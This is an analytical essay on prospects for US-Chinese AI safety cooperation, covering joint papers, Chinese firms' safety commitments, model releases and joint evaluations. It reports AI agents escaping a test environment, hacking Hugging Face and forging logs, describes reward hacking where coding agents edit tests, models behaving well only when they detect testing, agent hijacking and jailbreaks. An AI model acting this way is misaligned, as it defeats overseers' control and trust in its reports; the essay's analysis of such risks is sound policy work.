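Bucknall and colleagues assigned papers to countries by the authors' organisations, not their countries of origin. Suppose a student from Tsinghua does a doctorate at Berkeley and keeps writing papers with her old supervisor in Beijing. Those papers count as US-Chinese collaboration, but they come from a personal tie that no programme created. The same is true if she later takes a job at Tsinghua and writes with her Berkeley friends. If she stays in California and works only with other Chinese-born researchers there, her papers don't count as collaboration with China.

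Such ties must be common. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Much of the joint literature may therefore depend on Chinese students going to America. If fewer go, the number of joint papers would probably fall some years later, even if scientists in both countries were just as keen to work together.

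China's rise to first place in 2017 may not be much evidence of anyone's preferences either. Chinese AI research was growing very quickly, so an American who chose partners at random would have ended up with more Chinese ones.

Author lists also don't show how much each person did. One co-author may have run every experiment while another only read a draft. The lists can't include papers that people wanted to write but dropped because of a visa, an employer or a dean's concerns, and those papers would be the best evidence of unmet demand for joint research.

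### Some examples of joint work

Two international standards have the clearest record of who did what. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-governmental organisation set up under a UN framework, released one standard for testing the security of generative AI applications and another for testing large language models. Employees of the Chinese company Ant Group wrote most of the language model standard. Contributors and reviewers for the two standards included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as Baidu, Tencent and the voice-technology company iFLYTEK. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also took part. The applications standard has five tests for "excessive agency", where a system has too much freedom to act and could do things nobody intended.

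These standards show that a Chinese team can lead while Americans contribute. But reviewing a standard takes far less commitment than running an experiment, and the American participants shared no secrets. They also took part before the disputes of 2026.

Two papers on AI in science come closer to joint research. In one, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China studied how to control the misuse of scientific AI, mainly in chemistry, and built a set of adversarial tests for it. Microsoft's laboratory is in China, so the project may not have needed anyone in the United States. In the other, an international team that included a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University examined the risks of AI agents that do scientific work and suggested ways to reduce them. Concordia's 2024 edition lists both among notable Chinese papers. Neither seems to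 have needed a government agreement.

In a more recent proposal from November, *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) asked experienced Western researchers for advice, research partnerships and donations. They run a Chinese AI safety community whose courses often attract employees of AI laboratories. They want to audit the practice tasks that developers use in reinforcement learning, because a badly built task can teach a model to cheat. They report that two-thirds of the tasks in one set that Xiaomi published leaked information through the code's change history. The Chinese organisers would bring contacts inside companies, and Western partners would bring experience.

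Unprompted requests for joint research like this are hard to find among Chinese officials. But this one is a fundraising post on LessWrong, a Western forum popular with AI safety researchers, so its organisers had good reason to stress how much they need outsiders. They are also a young team without the backing of a university or ministry, which may be why they need outsiders more than Yao does.

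### Money, machines and careers

China has little private money for independent safety researchers. The analyst Nick Corvino wrote in October 2026 that they have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to move into, according to EconoTimes. He thinks this pushes people into established institutions. Chinese social organisations and Red Cross bodies received about 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research in all fields. Companies gave about three-quarters of the total, and a group that wants to publish embarrassing tests of companies' models might find it awkward to ask them for money. These figures don't show how much went to AI safety, so Corvino may be too gloomy, but the concentration of research groups at universities fits his account.

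Foreign donors would have to comply with China's rules for overseas nonprofits. An offer of joint research would therefore be worth the most to the people a foreign partner would find hardest to pay. A professor with a salary and state grants needs the money less.

Chinese academics probably need computing power. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese companies still train frontier models largely on Nvidia's recent chips, which they access through partners abroad, and universities are unlikely to be among the first to get access. Testing an existing open-weight model takes far less computing power than training a new one, so even a modest allowance from a partner could be enough for a serious safety project.

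Chinese scientists who are already prominent do not need an American co-author to be taken seriously. In 2024, 8 of the 11 groups on Concordia's list had a senior safety researcher who had received a best-paper award or nomination, or who ranked in the top 2% of scientists in their field by citations. An assistant professor might need such a co-author, and the high citation counts of joint papers would help with promotion, although those counts are surely high partly because good scientists seek each other out.

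Students may benefit most. A Western partner can host a doctoral student, introduce her at conferences and write a recommendation that an American admissions committee will trust. Her professor is proud when his best student goes to Stanford, but the Chinese government, which has made recruiting leading scientists a national priority, may worry that she won't come back. The government now offers foreign researchers a special visa and generous grants, according to The Straits Times, so it would presumably prefer joint projects that bring Americans to China.

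There doesn't seem to be a survey asking Chinese AI researchers whether they want American partners or what they would give up to have them. The closest evidence is travellers' reports. The host of *Nathan Goes to China*, from the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution, spent two weeks in China in July 2026, where he spoke to many researchers and company leaders and attended the launch of an AI safety hub in Beijing. He now argues against the view that China does not care about safety, but people who agree to discuss AI safety with a visiting podcaster are not a random sample.

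### Whether a Western partner helps or hurts

A Chinese academic who works on AI safety has more official backing than a few years ago. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, has five principles, including one on openness and cooperation and one on preventing loss of control. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI might come to pursue aims that conflict with what people expect of it, and so put humanity's existence at risk. According to Matt Sheehan, no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on the subject. Others read it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

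State media also treat at least one Western scientist as a respectable guest. Xinhua covered a safety forum at the July conference in Shanghai and quoted Bengio's warning that safeguards may not keep up with capabilities before turning to Chinese experts. A professor who brings someone like Bengio to a conference is likely to gain credit. But Bengio is Canadian, and an American from a leading company might be less welcome.

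Officials can approve of a research topic without making it a priority. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of highly advanced AI but ranked it medium to low because it seemed unlikely in the near term. If the people who award grants agree, an ambitious young researcher would do better to study the security of today's agents. Caixin reports that AI research in mainland China is more concentrated on fashionable topics than American research is. Safety research could benefit from this if it became fashionable, but for now the tendency probably favours the safety work closest to products.

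The political risk of working with a Western partner depends a good deal on who the partner is. In September 2026 a DeepSeek engineer, Liu Shengyu, argued in a widely shared blog post that everyone should have cheap and open access to the best AI. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it, and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced systems. Liu works for a company and was not writing about joint research, but a Tsinghua professor whose students read posts like his would find it easier to explain a project with Berkeley than one with Anthropic.

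## What Chinese AI companies do on safety and what they could gain

Many Chinese AI companies have promised in writing to make their models safer. In 2026 two of them took unusual steps, apparently without needing a foreign partner. Moonshot weakened a model's hacking ability before release, and Zhipu delayed publishing a model's weights.

### Two sets of promises

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax were among them. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, the companies promised to:

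- fund dedicated safety teams
- test their models rigorously, for example by having people attack them
- protect their data better
- secure the software and hardware their models run on
- be more open about their work and let outsiders oversee it
- do research on frontier safety, especially for AI agents and robots

None of these promises mentions foreign partners, and a company could keep all six without ever talking to one.

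CAICT, the research institute that helps run the alliance, asked the signatories to describe their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025. It wanted to compile good practice for the whole industry and cited the written safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. But nobody can enforce the commitments, and CAICT does not seem to have published each company's reply, so outsiders can't easily tell which companies kept which promises. The promise of outside oversight has had some visible result, since the newsletter ChinAI reports that CAICT published tests of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025.

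Three Chinese companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which came out of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu signed at the summit, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. These commitments are stricter in one respect, because signatories had to publish a policy by the Paris summit in February 2025 setting out what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below it. None of the three seems to have met that deadline.

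The Seoul signatories also promised to work towards sharing information, the closest either text comes to international exchange. An American official who asked Zhipu to warn foreign laboratories about a dangerous flaw would be asking for something the company had already accepted in principle.

Companies have a better record on research. In January 2025, researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy published a study of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Having two strong models debate a question helped the weak model become a better supervisor. Two months later, researchers at the social media company Xiaohongshu and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published another study of oversight. People found it easier to judge a critique of a critique than the original answer, but current models were poor at criticising their own work in this way.

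Alibaba's study appeared only a few weeks after the company signed the commitments, so its researchers must have started before then. Companies may have promised only what some of their staff were already doing.

### What the developers did in 2026

Before releasing its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Moonshot tried to make it less useful to hackers. The company removed cyber-related material from the training data and the practice environments used for reinforcement learning, while trying to keep the model's general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version that kept the material scored 90.5%. The earlier model had scored 33%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*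 (2026).

The removal therefore cut a 57.5-point gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, probably because a model that understands software well can work out much of the rest.

Moonshot's stated aim was also modest. It did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That limit rises whenever any laboratory releases a more capable model. Even so, Moonshot gave up some performance and published the comparison. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) calls this frankness unusual for a model launch, but notes that the announcement is a launch post, not a technical report.

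Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, announced GLM-5.3 in August and at first gave access only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). It also launched a service that uses the model to scan software for flaws, so defenders could start looking for them before attackers had the weights. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as a reason to delay open weights.

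The company said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring what the model did, and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training carries over when someone downloads the weights.

That training was weak. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards at least 64% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but they also acknowledged that the model could help defenders. Zhipu had signed both sets of commitments, and two of its leaders had signed IDAIS statements, so this is a warning against treating a company's signature as evidence of what its models will do.

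ByteDance and DeepSeek took less dramatic steps. In August, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) described a new top-level unit under Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive. The unit grew out of a global data team, and the work TechNode lists is mostly finding, generating, cleaning and grading training data, which any developer needs. But people who clean training data can also remove dangerous material, as Moonshot did, so the department could become important for safety even if ByteDance created it mainly to build better models.

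DeepSeek has worked on reward hacking by AI agents, a subject Concordia AI covered in its newsletter in October. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. For example, a coding agent rewarded when its program passes a set of tests might edit the tests. Safety researchers worry that a model that learns to cheat in training will also deceive people later. DeepSeek's customers want working code, so the company would have good reason to fix the problem even if nobody there worried about losing control of AI.

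### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has come closest in China to writing a safety policy like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. It published its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. For each danger, its staff consider where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, and which abilities that person would need. They then compare the model with two thresholds:

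- Below the yellow line, the laboratory can release the model normally and keep monitoring it.
- Between the yellow and red lines, it should strengthen the safeguards and limit who can use the model.
- Above the red line, it should stop developing or releasing the model.

Unlike Moonshot's rule, a fixed red line for hacking does not let a laboratory release more when a more powerful American model appears. The practical advantage of Moonshot's rule is that the company never has to hold back something its users could get elsewhere, so a purely competitive company would accept it more easily. But if every developer followed such a rule, the limit would keep rising.

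The middle category also poses a problem for open-weight developers. They can limit access to a model for a few weeks, as Zhipu did, but publishing the weights permanently removes the limit. A company that takes the yellow line seriously might have to keep some of its best models closed.

The laboratory wrote the framework for its own models, and other developers can ignore it. Graylin and colleagues point out that the laboratory, which might evaluate its competitors, also builds frontier models, does commercial work and receives state support. Alibaba might hesitate to accept an evaluation from an organisation with a rival model. The framework could still help a joint project get started, because it is similar enough to American company policies for engineers to compare thresholds and argue about the differences.

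### What a developer could gain

Developers of open-weight models have the greatest need for new methods. Stephen Casper, a researcher who discussed the International AI Safety Report at a Washington seminar in February 2026, said that developers of closed models have "a pretty rich toolkit". For open models, he saw risk management and governance as major bottlenecks alongside the technical problems (Xu, 2026, *Experts examine AI's potential risks*).

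Moonshot already has the main ingredients for a very good experiment: two similar models, one trained with the hacking material and one without it. A joint team could use them to find out how long the protection lasts:

1. They retrain the filtered model on hacking material.
2. They record how much data and computing power it takes to raise the score from 81% back to 90.5%.
3. They train smaller models with different material removed and see which removals are hardest to undo.

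Filtering would stop only casual misuse if a student could restore the skill in a weekend, but it would also stop many criminals if restoring it took millions of dollars. Outsiders with enough computing power could try the first two steps on the public weights, but they would need Moonshot's help to reproduce its test and its filter. Moonshot would learn whether giving up 9.5 points had made its model much safer.

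A Western partner might not know more than Moonshot about this. Anthropic and OpenAI rely heavily on controlling access to their strongest models, so academics and other open-weight developers might be better partners.

A developer also wants foreign customers to trust it. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese companies earn little at home from text models and general assistants, and that a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that American customers "just don't accept your API", meaning paid access to a model on the company's servers. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that he gave this as one reason for publishing weights. Customers who run the weights themselves don't have to send their data to China.

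A good result in a joint safety test would only partly reassure those customers. A European bank is probably more worried about its data, or about Beijing cutting off its service, than about whether the model will explain how to grow a virus. Alibaba sells its closed Qwen 3 Max through an API, so it can't answer doubts by pointing to the weights. It might therefore gain more from a joint test, but only if its customers care about what the partners tested.

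Early warning of flaws seems more valuable. Anthropic's researchers reported GLM-5.3's weak safeguards publicly after the release. If a partner had told Zhipu in July, the company could have retrained the model before releasing it. Early warning matters more for open-weight developers than for closed ones, which can still repair a model after release. An open-weight developer can publish a better version but can't recall the old one, so one good tester before release could save it more trouble than several afterwards.

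Developers might also want evidence to show their regulators. Cheung and Wang report that China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Chinese legal scholars have proposed letting companies publish basic models freely, reviewing frontier models before release, and keeping the most sensitive ones closed. One scholar, Huang Li, wants the government to ban companies from publishing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. If Beijing adopted such rules, a company with a well-regarded test would find it easier to argue that its next model was safe to publish.

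The same evidence might help a developer in court. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that the Supreme People's Court uses a fault-based approach for generative AI software. An injured person must show both that harm occurred and that the provider was at fault, and providers of more autonomous systems owe a greater duty of care. A developer that tested its agent thoroughly could use the results to show that it took care, but the results could also hurt its case if the tests found a problem that it ignored.

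For either purpose, a Chinese regulator or judge would probably prefer a test that CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory had endorsed. An American laboratory's approval alone might raise questions about what the company had shown the Americans.

### What it would cost

Chinese developers release models quickly. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and K3.1 Pro about 100 days later, so a six-month joint study could report on a model that few people still used. Partners could avoid this by building tests and methods that also work on the next model, but a product team with a launch date may not want to lend engineers to such general work.

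Safety research also uses scarce computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, Cheung and Wang report. That is much lower than the UN panel's estimate, which implies about 20%. By either figure, a Chinese developer would notice losing machines to a long series of safety experiments.

A joint test could also hurt a Chinese developer by exposing weaknesses in its model. Xiao reports that American officials have considered additional security reviews of Chinese models and open-weight systems. If an American partner found that a Chinese model was easy to misuse, those officials might cite the result to argue for restrictions. Partners could agree to give the developer 90 days to respond before publishing, as is common for ordinary software flaws. This would help before a release but much less afterwards,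 because other people would already have copies of the flawed weights.

Finally, the company would have to disclose information to rivals. To explain how it filtered its training data, Moonshot might have to describe the data, which could help Zhipu as much as it helped any American. Sharing could also carry legal risk, because officials at the Commerce Ministry's meetings raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Until companies knew which safety details counted as a leak, a cautious lawyer would tell engineers to share very little.

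These benefits and drawbacks vary between companies. Zhipu and Moonshot publish the weights of powerful models and seek foreign users, so they would probably benefit most. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, so it can limit access and monitor use at home. DeepSeek is harder to judge. Graylin and colleagues describe it as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model, so winning foreign customers may matter less to it than its reputation as a national champion.

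### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a Chinese model helped Hugging Face, a Western company that runs a website where developers publish and download open-weight models, deal with an attack by American AI agents. The agents, built on OpenAI models, had escaped from a test environment and hacked the company. OpenAI and cybersecurity researchers later said that nearly 700 agents had taken part and had forged logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*.

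Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the Zhipu model that preceded GLM-5.3, to defend itself. Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, writes that it did so after a proprietary American model refused its requests for help, citing Hugging Face's own disclosure. Xiao writes that the Chinese model "reportedly" helped contain an OpenAI agent. The use of GLM-5.2 is therefore fairly well established, but how much it helped end the attack is less clear, because neither Loke nor Xiao describes the tasks it did.

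Xiao takes the case as a sign of how important international cooperation is when AI fails. Hugging Face and Zhipu cooperated only in a loose sense, since Hugging Face could download GLM-5.2 and run it without anyone at Zhipu knowing. The incident better supports the argument, which Moonshot also makes, that open weights let organisations inspect and protect their own systems.

It also points to a problem that American and Chinese developers share. A defender who asks a model to analyse malicious code may sound a lot like an attacker, so it is hard to train a model to refuse criminals without also refusing people who need help in an emergency. The willingness to help that made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face may be much the same trait that Anthropic's researchers criticised in its successor.

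Security professionals from both countries could collect realistic requests, mark which ones a model should answer, and publish the easier part of the set. Developers could use it to reduce how often a model wrongly refuses or wrongly answers a request. The project would not require access to unreleased models, but the partners would have to decide how much detail about real attacks to include.

### The proposal that laboratories share information

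By early September, the Jerusalem Post reports, Washington had raised the idea of asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. A single anonymous source described the proposal to Reuters. It was unclear whether companies would warn each other directly or through their governments, and whether anyone would check that they did.

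The Chinese foreign, science and industry ministries did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no Chinese company seems to have answered the proposal in public. Other Chinese statements give some idea of the likely reaction. Xiao, writing a few days before the report, wanted a way to communicate about major incidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models and newly found vulnerabilities. But she would start with contact points in government agencies because, she argues, governments have the authority to manage a crisis, even though companies and universities have much of the expertise.

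Yuyuantantian had demanded proof that American companies faced equal rules, so it would probably find self-policing too weak. Graylin and colleagues found that people in China were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement, and a voluntary arrangement between companies would do little to reassure them.

So far the two governments have chosen something closer to Xiao's approach. The AI incident channel they agreed on later in September is between states. Officials can use it after a serious attack, but engineers are more likely to notice the small failures that come before one.

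Participants in a session at the July conference in Shanghai suggested a more practical way to share information. Graylin and colleagues report that participants cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies reduced the danger of collisions and misunderstandings while remaining rivals. Developers could similarly agree on names for types of AI incident, a standard form for reporting them, and a threshold at which they must warn others.

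A useful notice could be short. Suppose an agent escapes because its test environment can reach a forgotten internal server. The developer could describe the weakness, how its staff noticed the escape and how they fixed it, without revealing how it trained the model. An engineer in Beijing could check for the same mistake the same day. This would be coordination rather than joint research, but engineers who exchanged such notices for a year would have a much better idea of which problems were worth studying together.

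Lawfare identifies an interest that both governments might share, since each may become unhappy if anyone in the world can download a powerful hacking tool. Moonshot's decision to weaken K3.1 Pro suggests that at least one Chinese developer has begun to think similarly, and the draft ban on exporting AI that generates malware suggests that the Chinese government has too.

### How copying disputes affect trust

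American companies have reason to distrust the Chinese developers that would join such an arrangement, several of which they accuse of copying American models by distillation. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, so the dispute is mainly about distilling someone else's model without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities, according to Observatory Agent Phenomenology's *China AI Daily Brief* (2026). Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges. Moonshot's 3.4 million covered subjects including agents, coding and computer use, while DeepSeek's 150,000 concentrated on basic logic and alignment, including ways around censorship. These figures are Anthropic's own. In May Anthropic also warned that large-scale distillation could help Chinese laboratories come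 within a few months of American models, according to Fudan University.

That summer, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for "large scale distillation against U.S. models", and Bessent threatened sanctions, including placement on the Entity List, Lawfare reports. China's Commerce Ministry called such proposals double standards and "AI hegemonism", according to Xiao.

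The dispute complicates joint testing, because testing a model can look very much like copying it. An evaluator and someone distilling the model both send it thousands of difficult questions, often about coding or long tasks, and save the answers. If Moonshot's safety team tested Claude this way, Anthropic would have trouble telling whether the answers would go into a report or into the training data for the next Kimi model.

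It also makes one safeguard, account monitoring, very hard to share. Companies monitor accounts to catch people trying to misuse a model, and they can use similar methods to catch people copying it. Anthropic is unlikely to explain its monitoring to companies it has accused of evading it, even if the explanation would help them catch terrorists among their own users.

A company could avoid some of this problem by testing only its own models and sharing the scores, but its partner would have to trust them. Incident notices avoid more of it, because a description of a faulty test environment contains no answers to train on. Work on open-weight Chinese models avoids it too, because their developers have already released the weights.

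Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, may also give the new model the original's abilities without its refusals. A well-protected American model could then be used to make a poorly protected one, so companies in both countries should want to know whether this happens. An American and a Chinese university could study this by distilling one open-weight model into another and comparing which requests each refuses, without needing anything from Anthropic or Moonshot.

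## Testing models together

Two universities that wanted to compare which requests a distilled model refuses would first have to agree on a test and on how to run it, because a model's score depends partly on the tester's choices. Researchers now study those choices, often under the name of evaluation science.

### What evaluation science studies

A high score may overstate a model's ability. Zhipu placed the coding ability of its model GLM-5.2 roughly between those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, then tested the model on its own private benchmark. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6.

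Public tests often end up in training data, so a model can do well on them partly from memory. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on a public set of software problems and by 19 points on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language. Memory may not fully explain why the gap was larger on the private test, since the two tests call for somewhat different skills.

GLM-5.2's refusals were also misleading. It refused most requests with an openly criminal purpose, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. A tester who made only openly criminal requests would have thought it fairly safe. Models can also cheat on tests of agents, and CAISI has published an account of how they do it.

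Repeating a test doesn't always give the same result. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Later that month, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and included GLM-5.2 for comparison. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) lists GLM-5.2 at 24% on the same benchmark. The difference is small but larger than the margin of error CAISI gave for its own figure, and the joint assessment doesn't explain it. Prompts, time limits and the software around a model can all change a score. CAISI checked its own setup by first reproducing two of the scores Zhipu had published.

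Some models can detect when they are being tested. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that this is making pre-release testing harder, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’*. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test could pass and then misbehave with customers. Testers can check for this by giving a model the same opportunity to misbehave in an obvious test and in what looks like ordinary work, then comparing how often it misbehaves in each.

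Elicitation can also change a score. CAISI used a prompt from Zhipu for mathematics questions, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. The number of attempts can matter much more. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, a tester who tried only once would have a 90% chance of seeing it fail.

### What Chinese institutions have proposed

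Chinese institutions have asked for shared testing more often, and more officially, than for any other kind of joint safety work. Some want mutual recognition of results, where a regulator in one country accepts a test done in another instead of requiring a new one.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in July 2025, called for shared platforms for mutually recognised safety testing. Concordia AI notes that the plan was issued in the conference's name, not the central government's, and that it was unclear who would carry it out. At the same conference, CnAISDA released a new version of the safety commitments that Chinese companies had made the previous December. It adds to the original six promises by committing companies to join global dialogues on safety and help exchange good practice in assessing risks, though this still falls short of joint testing.

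In an expert report that November for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, contributors led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh complained that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border tests of frontier models. They wanted shared evaluation tools and testing platforms under the UN, according to *AI Safety in China #24*.

Mutual recognition has since been raised within TC260, a committee that writes Chinese standards. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for stronger international cooperation, such as exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. He would probably need the support of the bodies his vice-chairs come from, which are CAICT,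 the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and a state centre for evaluating information security. But TC260 published six priority areas for 2026 four days after the meeting, and mutual recognition was not among them.

The two countries would also have to test for the same things. CAICT wrote in November 2025 that Chinese and foreign tests use similar methods, but that foreign ones emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions while Chinese ones emphasise compliance with domestic laws and values. Three months later it widened its AI Safety Benchmark to include deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list.

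Companies register for CAICT's tests voluntarily and receive certificates afterwards, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT has usually left the models' names out of its published results. This would have to change before a foreign regulator could recognise a result, because the regulator would need to know which model had earned it.

Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) describes a closed-door discussion of evaluation, standards and cooperation that CnAISDA organised in July 2026. One of CnAISDA's members, such as CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory, would probably run any tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a test report based on Zhou's 45-degree law, calls for collective action on frontier risks.

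### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI already tests American and Chinese models side by side. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers 15 developers and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Concordia runs existing benchmarks and gives each model a capability score and a safety score. The most worrying models are capable ones with weak safeguards.

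Concordia tests hacking ability, for example, with CyBench, a set of "capture the flag" exercises in which the model has to break into a system. It tests safeguards with StrongReject, which uses 31 jailbreaks, or tricks for getting past a model's refusals. It also measures honesty, using MASK, because a dishonest model may misstate what it can do or what it intends.

The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest risk index had risen over the previous year in all four areas. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports increases of 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. Reasoning models were far more capable than others but about equally safe. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks.

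The results did not divide neatly by country. The risk indices for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry rose early and then fell for three Chinese models, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax. The sharp increase in loss-of-control risk came from Grok, an American model.

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a new version of the platform in July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes in method might explain part of the rise, and a severalfold rise in an index doesn't imply an equal rise in danger.

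The platform is a good argument for the sceptics, because Concordia did all this without a joint project. But Concordia probably tested the closed American models much as a customer would, with the companies' filters in place. CAISI can get versions with the filters switched off, which show what a model could do for someone who got past the filters. A Chinese tester is unlikely to get the same access.

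### American and British tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its best-known test of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* is the original source of the jailbreak figures of 94% and 8%. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when jailbroken.

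CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

The 94% figure is a fair warning to anyone who builds on DeepSeek's weights, but it is less useful for comparing the two countries. It counts responses, whether or not they would have helped a criminal. Ticong also reports, in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, that CAISI ran the weights on its own machines instead of using DeepSeek's service, so the test left out any filters DeepSeek adds for its customers. This was the right way to judge the risk of misuse, because criminals can download the weights too,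 but it shows less about how careful DeepSeek is with its own service.

Newer Chinese models have done better on some of these tests. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. Jailbreaks often made its answers to malicious questions less detailed, so a criminal who got past the refusal might still have learned little. But GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

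Chinese developers are also catching up in general ability. In April 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December. CAISI compares models by combining many benchmarks, using an approach based on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. On its scale, a model 400 points stronger than another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the weaker model has a 50% chance, the stronger one has about a 91% chance.

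The Kimi K3 assessment of 23 July 2026 was a fully joint test, although nobody from China took part. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in the simulated network attack, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best models did in 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards of the closed American models to measure their full ability.

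Because of how Moonshot's model was hosted, the testers could run only some of their cyber tests. Their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability therefore depends on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. A Chinese developer can't stop foreigners from testing its open-weight models, but it can help them get accurate results, and Moonshot's help might have made this estimate more accurate.

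### Whether the tests make joint work harder

American officials have presented some of these results in a way that would put off a Chinese partner. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the DeepSeek report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Scientists at Chinese state institutes also could not comfortably put their names to some of what CAISI measured. It had counted how often the models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives, and its test of Kimi K2 Thinking that November included a score for agreement with the party.

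The 2026 reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would be easier to sign because neither includes a test of political content. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models.

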